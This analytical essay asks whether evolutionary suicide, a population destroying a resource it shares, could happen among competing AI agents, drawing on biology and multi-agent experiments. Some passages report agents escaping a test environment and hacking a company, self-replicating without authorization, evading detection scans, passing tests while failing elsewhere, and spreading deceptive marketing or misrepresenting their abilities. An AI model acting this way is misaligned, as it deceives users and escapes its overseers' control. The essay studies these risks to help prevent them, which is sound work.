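The second explanation is selection between populations. Populations with a suicidal trait die out, those without it survive, and the survivors' descendants settle the empty places. Rankin and colleagues cite a study of water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds and streams. Aggressive males did better than their local rivals but worse across a network of local populations, because they harmed the females around them.

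For such selection to work, a doomed population must die out before it spreads its trait to too many others. Suppose the snails in one lake take 50 years to destroy themselves, and one in ten carriers that reach another lake has descendants that take over there. If one carrier reaches another lake every ten years, the trait spreads from each doomed lake to an average of 0.5 others, and it gradually disappears. If one arrives every year, the average is five, and the trait becomes more common.

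Some migration is still necessary, because without it the empty lakes would stay empty. The soil microbes meet both requirements because their colonists can enter empty sites but not occupied ones. Few animals are restricted in this way. For example, a snail that floats into an occupied lake can breed with the snails already there.

A species is also safer when it is divided among more populations. If each lake is independently empty or doomed half the time, three lakes are all empty or doomed at once an eighth of the time, and 20 lakes only about a millionth of the time. A species that lives as a single well-mixed population doesn't have this protection.

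Having many isolated populations is not enough protection if they all evolve in the same direction. Selection favours harder grazing in every lake, so every population moves towards the point of collapse, and there may be no healthy population left to resettle the others. Selection between populations can preserve only those that differ in some lasting way, such as snails whose shells wear out when they graze too hard. It can make such limits on grazing more common among the surviving populations, but it does not save a population that lacks one.

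## Do these models apply to competing AI agents?

Selection can change a population of computer programs if someone copies them with variation. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as comparing prices and placing orders. Suppose a company runs 100 agents that all look up prices in one database. Each sends 10 queries a second, and the database can barely keep up. Every hour, the company replaces all the agents with slightly altered copies of the one that got the most answers. If one copy sends 11 queries a second, it gets more answers than the others, so an hour later all the agents descend from it.

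The database takes 1 millisecond of processing time to answer a query and 0.1 milliseconds to reject one. When it is overloaded, rejecting queries uses time that it could have used to answer others.

| Queries per agent per second | Answers per agent per second |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0 |

As long as an overloaded database still answers some queries, an agent that sends a tenth more than its rivals gets about a tenth more answers. The company therefore keeps selecting for higher rates until no agent gets any answers at all. Whether real agents could ruin themselves in this way depends on five premises:

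1. People or programs copy agents with variation, and the copies inherit the trait in question.
2. The agents that spread are those that beat their rivals, whether or not they serve users better.
3. The rivalry uses up something that all the agents need, such as compute (processing power), bandwidth, attention or trust.
4. The loss has a threshold, beyond which the resource or the population cannot recover.
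5. The change outruns the operators, the people or companies that run the agents and could correct it.

If only the first three premises hold, the result is waste or a slow decline. Evolutionary suicide also requires the threshold. The fifth premise has no counterpart in the lake, where nobody could intervene to save the snails.

### Earlier arguments about space colonists and future minds

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument about space travel in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He considered colonists who settle around a star and later launch "seeds" towards stars farther out. If nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled places, Hanson argued, only colonists who keep up the highest sustainable average speed stay near the frontier. Suppose one lineage averages 10% of the speed of light, and another 10.1% because it uses more of each star's resources to launch its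 seeds. After 10,000 years, the second lineage is 10 light-years ahead and reaches the unclaimed stars first.

This kind of selection needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists go through many because they travel short distances between settlements. Colonists who travel much farther at each step go through few, and may behave differently.

In *The future of human evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described futures in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organization, but competition gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which forms of life succeed.

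Neither argument describes evolutionary suicide, because the winners survive. Hanson's fastest colonists can use up one star's resources and live on the next.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) used evolutionary reasoning to argue that competition among companies and militaries will favour AIs that deceive people and seek power. His argument shares the first two of the five premises. However, he was mainly concerned with harm to humans, whereas the five premises concern harm to the agents' own population or to the resource they share.

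### Copying with variation

Hendrycks relies on biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones (though they need not be exact copies), and some variants must spread faster than others. Web browsers changed in this way as users moved to Chrome and rival companies imitated it, while Internet Explorer fell out of use.

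Selection could act on AI at three levels, which differ in speed and in what the competitors share. The times in the table are rough illustrations.

| What competes | How a trait spreads | Time per generation | What rivals might use up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | An operator deletes some agents and duplicates others | Minutes to days | Compute, bandwidth |
| Products | Users switch to whatever seems to work best | Weeks to months | Attention, users' trust |
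| Developers | Successful companies grow and others imitate them | Years | Public trust in AI |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes training from this kind of selection. It compares training an agent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models selection among products. In its simulated population of 512 users, less successful users copy how more successful ones choose and instruct their AI assistants.

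The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the most detailed criticism in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a minimum. Engineers borrow ideas from rival companies and redesign systems in large steps, so AI systems do not form separate family lines that change gradually.

This is a serious problem for adaptive dynamics, which assumes small and rare mutations. A single redesign could push a population over an extinction boundary or bring it back to safety. Borrowing can also help or harm, since a harmful trait can spread between companies without one replacing another. But large steps and borrowing do not prevent selection, so the first premise can hold even where the equations do not.

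An operator could test whether a trait is inherited by measuring how closely copies resemble their predecessors in that trait. If agents' query rates were unrelated to those of the versions they came from, selection could not raise the rate. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model, not just the model's abilities.

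### Beating rivals or serving users

A product spreads if it is useful, but Hendrycks notes that it may also spread if it only appears useful. He adds that an agent under weak rules has more options than one under strict rules. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and sometimes more.

Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, but selection has not made them selfish. AI systems are likewise being domesticated as long as humans decide which ones to copy. Domestication does not make them safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs. The outcome depends on which traits the breeders want and how well they can recognize them.

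In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, classifies the examples of AI evolution under breeder control as domestication because humans set the tests and control reproduction at each stage.

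A breeder can select for the wrong thing by accident. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with agents that solved arithmetic problems. The agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong, and each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. Altered copies of successful agents replaced bankrupt ones. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes.

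The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned this. When Pilgrim and colleagues stopped charging for tokens and imposed a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, accuracy rose to 94%. In a third set of runs without selection, accuracy did not fall. Selection can therefore make agents worse at their job without their intending it, but in this experiment the designer's choice of criterion determined whether accuracy rose or fell.

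Designers also can't test for everything. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) objects that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, which may hide rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it, but a million uses would produce about 100 such failures.

A selfish agent might behave well during tests to avoid deletion. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. Their answer works against an argument about scheming agents, but a variant that happens to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere can spread without any motives.

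Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because successful deception does not affect whether it is copied. This is convincing for a model that its operator copies regardless of results, but less so for products, because a company that notices users staying longer with a flattering assistant may keep the flattery in the next version.

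An operator could test the second premise for a given system by measuring how fast each version spreads and, independently, how well it serves its users. If the versions that spread fastest serve users worse, the premise holds for that system.

### Why ranking agents wastes more

Suppose ten agents share a database and each completes 100 tasks a day. The operator replaces one with a new version that floods the database with queries, which reduces its own output by 2 tasks a day and that of each of the other nine by 5. The new version loses to the old one by 98 tasks to 100 if the operator tests each alone, but it wins by 98 to 95 if the operator ranks all ten after they run together for a day.

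Once all ten agents flood the database, each loses 2 tasks because of its own flooding and 45 because of the others', leaving it with 53 completed tasks. An agent that stopped would still finish 3 tasks behind the rest. When agents are ranked, they can gain by harming rivals as well as by doing good work. Similarly, players in the earlier contests spent more when only the difference in payoffs mattered.

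Giving each agent its own score does not solve the problem if the scores come from the same run, because rivals can still affect them. Suppose the operator copies every agent that completes at least 87 tasks. When three agents flood the database, they complete 88 tasks each and the other seven complete 85, so only those three are copied.

Operators still have reasons to rank agents. If all tasks become harder one day, every score falls, but the ranking shows which agents are better. As in the earlier contests, agents also gain less from harming rivals in a large population if each agent can affect only a few others.

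The arithmetic market did not test this effect. Pilgrim and colleagues removed an agent when its own balance fell below zero, but chose parents from the five most profitable agents. Agents could not reduce one another's scores, so accuracy fell because of a poor selection criterion, not sabotage.

### A resource that all the agents need

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) argues that autonomous AI devices already compete for finite shared resources. In its experiments and mathematics, individual learning and greater variety among the models both make overload more likely when the resource is scarce, but forming groups reduces the danger.

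Compute and bandwidth usually have owners, who can ration them or charge for their use. Suppose the database's owner charges 0.3 cents for every query, including rejected ones, and an answer is worth 1 cent. If the company copies the most profitable agent instead of the one with the most answers, escalation stops at about 27 queries a second. At that rate, 30% of queries get an answer, so another query earns 0.3 cents on average, the same as it costs. A charge of 1 cent would stop escalation at about 10 queries a second, before the agents waste any capacity.

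Trust is harder to protect because nobody owns it. An agent that exaggerates a product's quality may win a sale, but it makes users slightly less willing to believe any agent. It gets all of the gain and bears only a small part of the loss. Attention is similar, since each message makes a person less likely to read the next one, whoever sent it.

The third premise is therefore strongest for products that compete for attention and trust, and weakest for agents that pay for the compute they use. An experiment could test this premise for a given resource by letting one agent use more of it and measuring whether the others do worse. If they do, it would matter whether that agent pays for the damage.

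### Thresholds

The overloaded database has no threshold beyond which it can't recover. If every agent goes back to sending 10 queries a second, each will again get 10 answers a second. Like the pump that feeds a chemostat, the database keeps supplying new capacity regardless of past overuse.

Shutting down failing agents can relieve the overload. Suppose each agent needs at least 5 answers a second to do its job, and all 100 agents reach that limit when each sends 55 queries a second. If the company then shuts down half of them, each remaining agent gets about 16 answers a second. Escalation may start again among them, but this is evolutionary deterioration, not evolutionary suicide.

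Trust can have a real threshold, as in an Allee effect, where a population that falls below a certain size keeps shrinking. Suppose a shopping site needs users to file 400 reports of bad products a week to keep its ratings reliable. If each user files a report every two weeks, the site needs 800 users. If agents that exaggerate drive the number of users from 900 down to 750, the site gets only 375 reports a week. The ratings become less reliable, so more users leave, and this continues even if the agents stop exaggerating.

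Nobody has shown that trust in AI agents behaves this way. A company could look for a threshold by reducing the pressure in one small market and seeing whether users return. But a full recovery would show only that this market had not yet crossed a threshold.

Copies of an agent can also fail together for a reason unrelated to a shared resource. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that instances of one AI lineage share infrastructure and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A single fault may therefore affect all of them at once, so having many copies gives less protection than the snails got from living in many separate lakes.

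The same paper uses a model by Brennan and Lo of how selection acts under such common risks. For example, suppose that good and bad rounds are equally likely. A risky action triples an agent's copies in a good round and leaves none in a bad one, while a cautious action leaves the number unchanged. A lineage whose members all take the risk dies out in the first bad round. A large lineage in which a quarter take it grows by about 6% a round in the long run, faster than with any other mixture. Selection can therefore favour caution when the danger comes from outside, but it does not favour restraint in the same way when the agents cause the danger together, because the restrained lineage suffers from the others' behaviour too.

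History provides limited reassurance. A participant in a discussion on Boudry's newsletter points out that computer viruses and worms have spread since the 1980s and the internet has not collapsed. But Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses do not mutate, so this is weak evidence about software that evolves. Boudry also observes that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, but parasites that did so would usually have died out with their hosts, so the surviving ones are a biased sample.

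### Change that outruns correction

In the database example, suppose each hourly generation sends 10% more queries than the last. The rate then takes 18 generations to rise from 10 to 55, the point at which the agents can no longer do their jobs. That is only 18 hours, so an operator who checks the agents once a week would miss it. For a product with a new version every three months, 18 generations would take four and a half years.

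Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, with perhaps several passing in minutes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolvable AI could pass on improvements it has acquired or designed, without waiting for useful mutations. Both points matter most for running copies of an AI, which are also where the operator can intervene most easily.

Products and developers change more slowly, so regulators and customers have more time to respond. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition. Airlines had reason to invest in safety because customers and courts could connect an accident with a particular company. Boudry and Friederich give the example of Pan Am, whose security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy.

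It is harder to assign blame for a gradual loss of trust to which many agents have each contributed a little. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aircraft or reactors, which makes its possible failures harder to list in advance, but they see no reason to think this would make AI selfish.

Efforts to control AI agents can change how they evolve. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, Müller and colleagues claim in their paper that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will favour traits that help AI escape it. For example, if a scan deletes 99% of unauthorized copies, the remaining 1% are the ones it could not detect, and their descendants may be hard to detect too. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) likewise warns that a safeguard can reduce the current population while changing which descendants survive.

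These models apply only if agents copy themselves outside an operator's control. Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, cite reports that AI systems have replicated themselves without being explicitly asked to and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible.

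A reader who disagrees with Boudry cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that agents can escape control, but evolution would also require variants that pass on their differences and compete over many generations. Boudry considers this danger serious enough to support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

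To check the fifth premise, an operator needs to know how long a harmful trait takes to spread and how long it takes to notice the trait, find its cause and remove it. The premise fails wherever correction is reliably faster than spread. Comparing average times is not enough, because a single late correction could let the population cross a threshold.

### Three advantages over biology

AI operators have three ways to prevent a collapse that are not available to a population of snails. First, they can choose the selection criterion. The company in the database example could copy the agent that gets the most answers per query. Agents would then gain no advantage by flooding the database, and the company would not have to identify the ones that do.

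Second, agents might foresee the collapse and agree to prevent it. Unlike snails, 100 agents could each accept a limit of 10 queries a second. But an agent that broke the agreement would get more answers, so someone would have to detect and punish violations. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AIs would direct their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. Each developer or AI may well plan its own future this way, but that doesn't give them a common plan.

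Third, operators can restore earlier versions of agents from stored copies, whereas a snail population has no stored copies of its original type. Deleting every agent and restarting last week's version would undo a week of selection in minutes.

Restoring agents from a stored copy does not bring back users who have left the shopping site or remove copies of the agents that have escaped to other computers. The restored agents also have any flaw they had when the operator stored them. Restoring agents works best when the resource recovers as quickly as the database does.

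### When the operators compete

Now suppose two companies own 50 agents each, and each agent sends 50 queries a second. Each company can restore an older version of its agents that sends only 10. The next table shows the total answers per second each company receives.

| Choice | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither restores the old version | 278 | 278 |
| Only A restores it | 130 | 648 |
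| Both restore it | 500 | 500 |

Both companies would do better if both went back to their old agents. But each company gets more answers by keeping its new agents, whatever the other does. Both can foresee the outcome and have the old versions in storage, but this gives neither a reason to go back alone.

Competition also weakens a company's control over which traits are selected. A company can still choose its agents for honesty, but if exaggeration attracts more customers, it may lose business to one whose agents exaggerate. Selection among companies then favours exaggeration. This happens only if customers fail to recognize or value honesty. In the aviation example, by contrast, competition among airlines improved safety because passengers wanted it and accidents were visible.

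Developers may also take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect among players in a simulated race. It also reports less unsafe behaviour when players' private risk was greatest. This fits the distinction between private and shared losses, although a simplified game can't establish how real companies behave.

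An enforced agreement between operators can restore the advantages that competition removes. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the behaviour of future colonists depends on how strongly they coordinate, and biology offers only local coordination, such as within a body or a tribe. Hendrycks also accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the struggles that drive natural selection among AIs.

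Coordination is simple for the database because its owner can limit both companies to 500 queries a second. Neither company then loses by restoring the old version. Users' trust in AI agents has no single owner who could set such a limit, so competing companies would need a regulator or a binding agreement among themselves.

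## What happens when artificial agents compete for a shared resource?

Artificial agents have exhausted shared resources in several experiments, but nobody appears to have shown selection driving such a population extinct. In most experiments that ended in collapse, the agents learned or chose to take too much, and nobody copied the successful ones or deleted the rest. Selection has made simulated agents less accurate and has favoured strategies that badly deplete a shared stock, but in those experiments the population could not die out. Automated traders waste measurable sums of money and computing capacity, but the markets and networks they use still work.

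### Learning agents that ran out of apples

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) simulates a group of agents that collect apples on a map. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents pick bare stays bare until the game restarts. Each agent learns by trial and error, and its only reward is the apples it collects.

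At first the agents moved at random and left plenty of apples. After about 900 games, they picked so efficiently that the apples ran out about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably, so the collapse came from competition, not an inability to learn restraint.

From about the 1,500th game the harvest recovered, because the agents had started to fight. Each could fire a beam that removed a rival from the game for 25 steps. Firing it brought no benefit while apples were plentiful, but once they were scarce it left more for the agent that fired. If every agent played for 75 steps between hits, a quarter of them would be absent at any time. With fewer agents picking, the apples lasted for the whole game. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents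 harvested much less sustainably. Fighting protected the food supply in the same way in the harvesting model with direct competition.

The recovery depends on how the agents learn. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reproduced both the collapse and the recovery with the learning algorithm that Perolat and colleagues used. But agents that learned with PPO, a newer algorithm of the type most such research now uses, kept overharvesting even after prolonged training.

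The recovery also depended on the restarts. By the 1,500th game the agents had run out of apples hundreds of times, and each time the next game started with a full stock. A population that destroys its only food supply does not get a new one, so it cannot improve through repeated attempts as the agents did.

Learning resembles selection because behaviour that earns an agent apples becomes more common. But the same agents stay in the game throughout, so these results show that rivals can exhaust a resource without any selection among them.

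### Language models that share a fishery

Language models can make the same mistake without any training in the game. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model catch fish from the same lake. Every month each agent decides how much to catch, the agents discuss the results, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

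The agents can catch 50 tons of fish a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 after one month and to 40 after two, and the agents catch the last fish in the third. Their total catch is 160 tons, compared with 600 tons over a year at 10 tons each a month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this scenario and in two others with the same mathematics, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. GPT-4o did best. Its groups preserved the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus and 7% for GPT-4. Many of the other models used up the resource in the first month.

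Even successful groups were vulnerable to a selfish newcomer. When an agent instructed to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, however, the others talked the newcomer into taking less.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Groups lasted significantly longer when the prompt made each agent consider what would happen if everyone did the same. This suggests that better reasoning should protect the resource, but later evidence is mixed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences used a commons more sustainably. It also cites a study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models were less willing to pay to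 punish freeloaders and more likely to freeload themselves.

Agents may also recognize what would help but fail to agree on it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a fishery wrote their own laws as short computer programs and voted on them. A law could punish excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group but voted them down. Extended reasoning helped only partly. In the hardest of the three settings, fishing alone could not support all five agents, so restraint by itself would not have been enough.

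### Newer models and a shared energy reserve

The clearest measurements of 2026 models test how scarce a shared resource must be before the models deplete it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model the role of households sharing an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and produces a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day, so together the four need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. They can also switch off some appliances or buy electricity from the grid.

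The reserve renews itself fastest when it is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the renewal rate and ran each condition ten times with each of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. They told each agent to keep its own electricity service going and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate.

The next table shows how far the reserve was below half full, averaged over a run. The last two columns give the same figure for calculated benchmarks, in which every household pursues only its own interest.

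| Fastest renewal per round | Language models | Patient selfish users | Impatient selfish users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 13–36% | 0 | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39–58% | 0 | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as renewal could meet the demand of 11 kWh, and all three depleted it when renewal fell short. In the last condition the shortage was only 1.83 kWh a night, which the households could have eliminated by cutting their combined consumption of 40 kWh by about 5%.

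The benchmarks differ only in how much weight they give to the future. Patient users value electricity ten rounds ahead at about 60% of its present value, and impatient ones at about 35%. Patient users preserve the reserve even though they are self-interested, because with only four households, each suffers a noticeable part of the damage it does. The language models behaved like the impatient users. Their failure therefore differs from the tragedy of the snails, because restraint would have benefited a household that looked far enough ahead, whereas it never benefited an individual snail.

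The experiment shows depletion and worse service, but not an irreversible collapse. Households can refill even an empty reserve with their daytime surplus, and they can use the grid in the meantime. As in GovSim, nobody replaces agents that do badly.

### Copying the agents that do best

Evolutionary suicide requires selection, and a few experiments add it by letting successful language-model agents pass on their instructions or strategies. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which one agent gives up some units of a resource and another receives twice as many. After each generation, the better-performing half survived and advised the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, under this rule cooperation increased over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o, and did not increase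 reliably with Gemini 1.5.

The game has no shared stock to exhaust. Its design also leaves the cause uncertain, because new agents might write more cooperative strategies than their predecessors even if nobody selected the best performers. Pilgrim and colleagues checked for such a bias in their arithmetic market by replacing two agents at random in each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The increase was not statistically significant, but it could mean that prompts tend to improve when rewritten. In ten runs with selection and a charge for output, accuracy fell, so selection was strong enough to outweigh any such tendency. In eight of them, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which did not happen in any run without selection.

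The arithmetic market also lacks a shared resource. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* combines selection with a resource that users can destroy. Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) each wrote hundreds of strategies as short programs. Half of the strategies came from prompts asking for a selfish approach and half from prompts asking for a collective one.

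In each of the game's 20 rounds, a restrained user takes its share of half the stock and a greedy user takes twice as much. If all users are restrained, a full stock grows back completely. If all users are greedy in the same round, the stock is gone for the rest of the game.

A user gains more from greed in a larger group. By the paper's formulas, if one user is greedy in every round and the others are always restrained, the greedy user in a group of four collects 15% more over the game than if it were restrained too. In a group of 64, it collects 97% more. The greedy user cuts the stock by more than half in the small group, which reduces its later harvests, but by only about 2% in the large one.

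Selection worked through imitation, with the 512 simulated users tending to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. After 2,000 generations, the results were as follows.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who ask for a collective approach | 56% | 19% |
| Welfare, from 0% (worst possible) to 100% (best possible) | 91% | 15% |
| Total harvest per game, in full stocks | 9.6 | 2.4 |

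The last row follows from the paper's definition of welfare. Even restrained users take half the stock each round, so a harvest of 2.4 full stocks over 20 rounds means the stock averaged less than a quarter full. Random changes in the simulation favoured neither attitude, so without selection about half the users would have asked for a collective approach. In large groups, selection therefore favoured the users who ran the resource down.

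Small populations made the earlier contests more wasteful, but small groups preserved the resource here because each user competes for imitators with all 512 users, not just the other three in its group. A group of four that ruins its stock therefore falls behind the groups that do not. Stronger selection even increased welfare in the groups of four, because it favoured Gemini, whose strategies did well in small groups even when it was prompted for selfish ones.

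This is the closest that an experiment with language models has come to collapse caused by selection. But the number of users never changes. Users who exhaust the resource do poorly and may copy someone else, but they don't disappear. Every game also starts with a full stock, so the next generation does not inherit the damage.

### Programs that can die out

In older simulations, programs reproduce on their own and can disappear. The review *Models of Extinction* describes Tierra, a system by the biologist Thomas Ray that starts with one program that copies itself imperfectly. Its descendants compete for memory and processor time. Program "species" appear and go extinct, but the programs cannot use up processor time for good because, as with the overloaded database, the computer supplies more at every moment.

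A population of programs can also die out for reasons unrelated to competition. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) used a similar system, Avida, to evolve populations of different sizes for 250,000 generations.

| Programs in the population | Populations that went extinct |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47 of 100 |
| 20 | 1 of 100 |
| 30 or more | 0 |

The programs in the populations that went extinct had evolved large genomes, which accumulated harmful mutations until none of the programs' offspring could survive. The smallest populations were therefore at the greatest risk of extinction, as in mutational meltdown.

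*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) is closer to the harvesting model. Its agents, controlled by small neural networks, feed on a resource that grows in their world, and they reproduce, mutate and die without the world restarting. The population first grew on plentiful food. As it evolved, it consumed more, and the resource declined before levelling off. The paper concludes that at least a local tragedy of the commons took place.

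The population did not destroy itself, because a little of the resource keeps appearing spontaneously even where the agents have eaten everything. In the lake example, this would be like new plants drifting in from elsewhere, so that grazing could never remove them permanently. The experiment therefore lacks the threshold beyond which a decline becomes evolutionary suicide.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language-model agents in a simulated world reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths. But resources were abundant in that test, so it could not show what happens when demand exceeds supply.

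Researchers could combine the missing parts in one experiment. Agents would inherit their harvesting rate with small changes, reproduce according to how much they collect, and live on a stock that never resets and cannot recover once it falls below a certain level. In a second set of runs, the researchers would pick parents at random. If only the populations under selection died out, the experiment would demonstrate evolutionary suicide in artificial agents, at least under laboratory conditions.

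### Competition for an audience

Some agents compete for people's approval rather than for fish or energy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users, and then measured how else the models had changed.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
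| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes occurred even when El and Zou explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. The training rewarded messages that the audience preferred, and false claims evidently made some messages more persuasive.

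A 188.6% rise in disinformation means almost three times as much, but that could still be a small amount if there was little to begin with. The audiences were simulated, and real customers might be harder to deceive or might punish a seller they catch lying. Above all, the figures measure the content of the messages, not changes in the audience's trust. They support the idea that competition can reward exaggeration, but not that exaggeration uses up trust or that trust has a threshold.

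Training also differs from replacing unsuccessful agents with copies of successful ones. So does the process in a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues, which Pilgrim and colleagues describe. Agents bidding for contracts reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions, and they came to win more contracts by misrepresenting what they could do. Each agent changed itself, so there was no selection among agents.

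### Bots that crowd one another out

Automated programs already compete for shared server capacity outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* cites the example of crawlers (programs that download web pages) that collected training data for language models from small code-hosting websites. The crawlers sent so many requests that they accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

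The best measurements concern trading bots on blockchains, which are shared public records of transactions. The network adds transactions in blocks, and each block has limited room. Order matters because when a token costs less on one exchange than on another, the first bot to buy it takes the profit and closes the price gap. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) modelled how bots on the Ethereum blockchain compete for an earlier place by bidding up transaction fees.

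Many bots now compete by trying repeatedly. On Ethereum, a bot can watch the public queue of waiting transactions and act when it sees an opportunity. Rollups, which are cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, keep their queues private. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these practices, explains that bots on rollups therefore send a stream of speculative transactions, many of which fail because there is nothing to gain at that moment.

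Low fees make it worthwhile for bots to submit many transactions that fail. Suppose that catching a price gap earns $2. If each attempt costs 10 cents, a bot breaks even when one attempt in 20 succeeds. If each costs 1 cent, one success in 200 is enough, and the 199 failed attempts still take up block space. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that such strategies became profitable when an upgrade in March 2024 cut the cost of using rollups. On the five rollups it studied, more than 80% of failed transactions were attempted token swaps, and about half of those targeted a single pair of tokens. The bots rarely paid extra for priority. On the fastest rollups, their failed transactions clustered at the very beginning of each block, which suggests that the bots were competing on speed.

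Ethereum has such waste too. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) counted 4.16 million transactions that trading bots sent through the public queue, where they can be charged for failed attempts. Of these, 577,119 (about 14%) changed nothing on the blockchain. Bots that searched speculatively for price gaps succeeded much less often on the rollups Optimism and Base than on Ethereum.

Adding capacity may not solve the problem. A model in *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) predicts that speculative transactions take up a disproportionate share of any added block space. Raising the minimum fee works better in the model because it makes failed attempts less profitable, just as a charge per query stopped escalation among the agents that shared a database.

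In these results, competition wastes block space but does not cause a collapse, because each new block has its full capacity again, however many failed attempts filled the last one. Profit probably does select among bots, since operators have little reason to keep a bot that loses money and good reason to copy one that makes money. But the measurements count transactions and do not record which bots were copied from which, so they cannot show how much of the waste is due to selection.

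### Speed races on stock exchanges

High-frequency trading firms compete in a similar way on ordinary stock exchanges. When a share's price changes on one exchange, the old price remains available on another for an instant, and the fastest firm can trade at it. This is called latency arbitrage. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes how firms pay for early access to price data and place their computers next to the exchange's own. A firm benefits from its speed only while its rivals are slower, so spending can escalate, much as trees competing for light grow taller.

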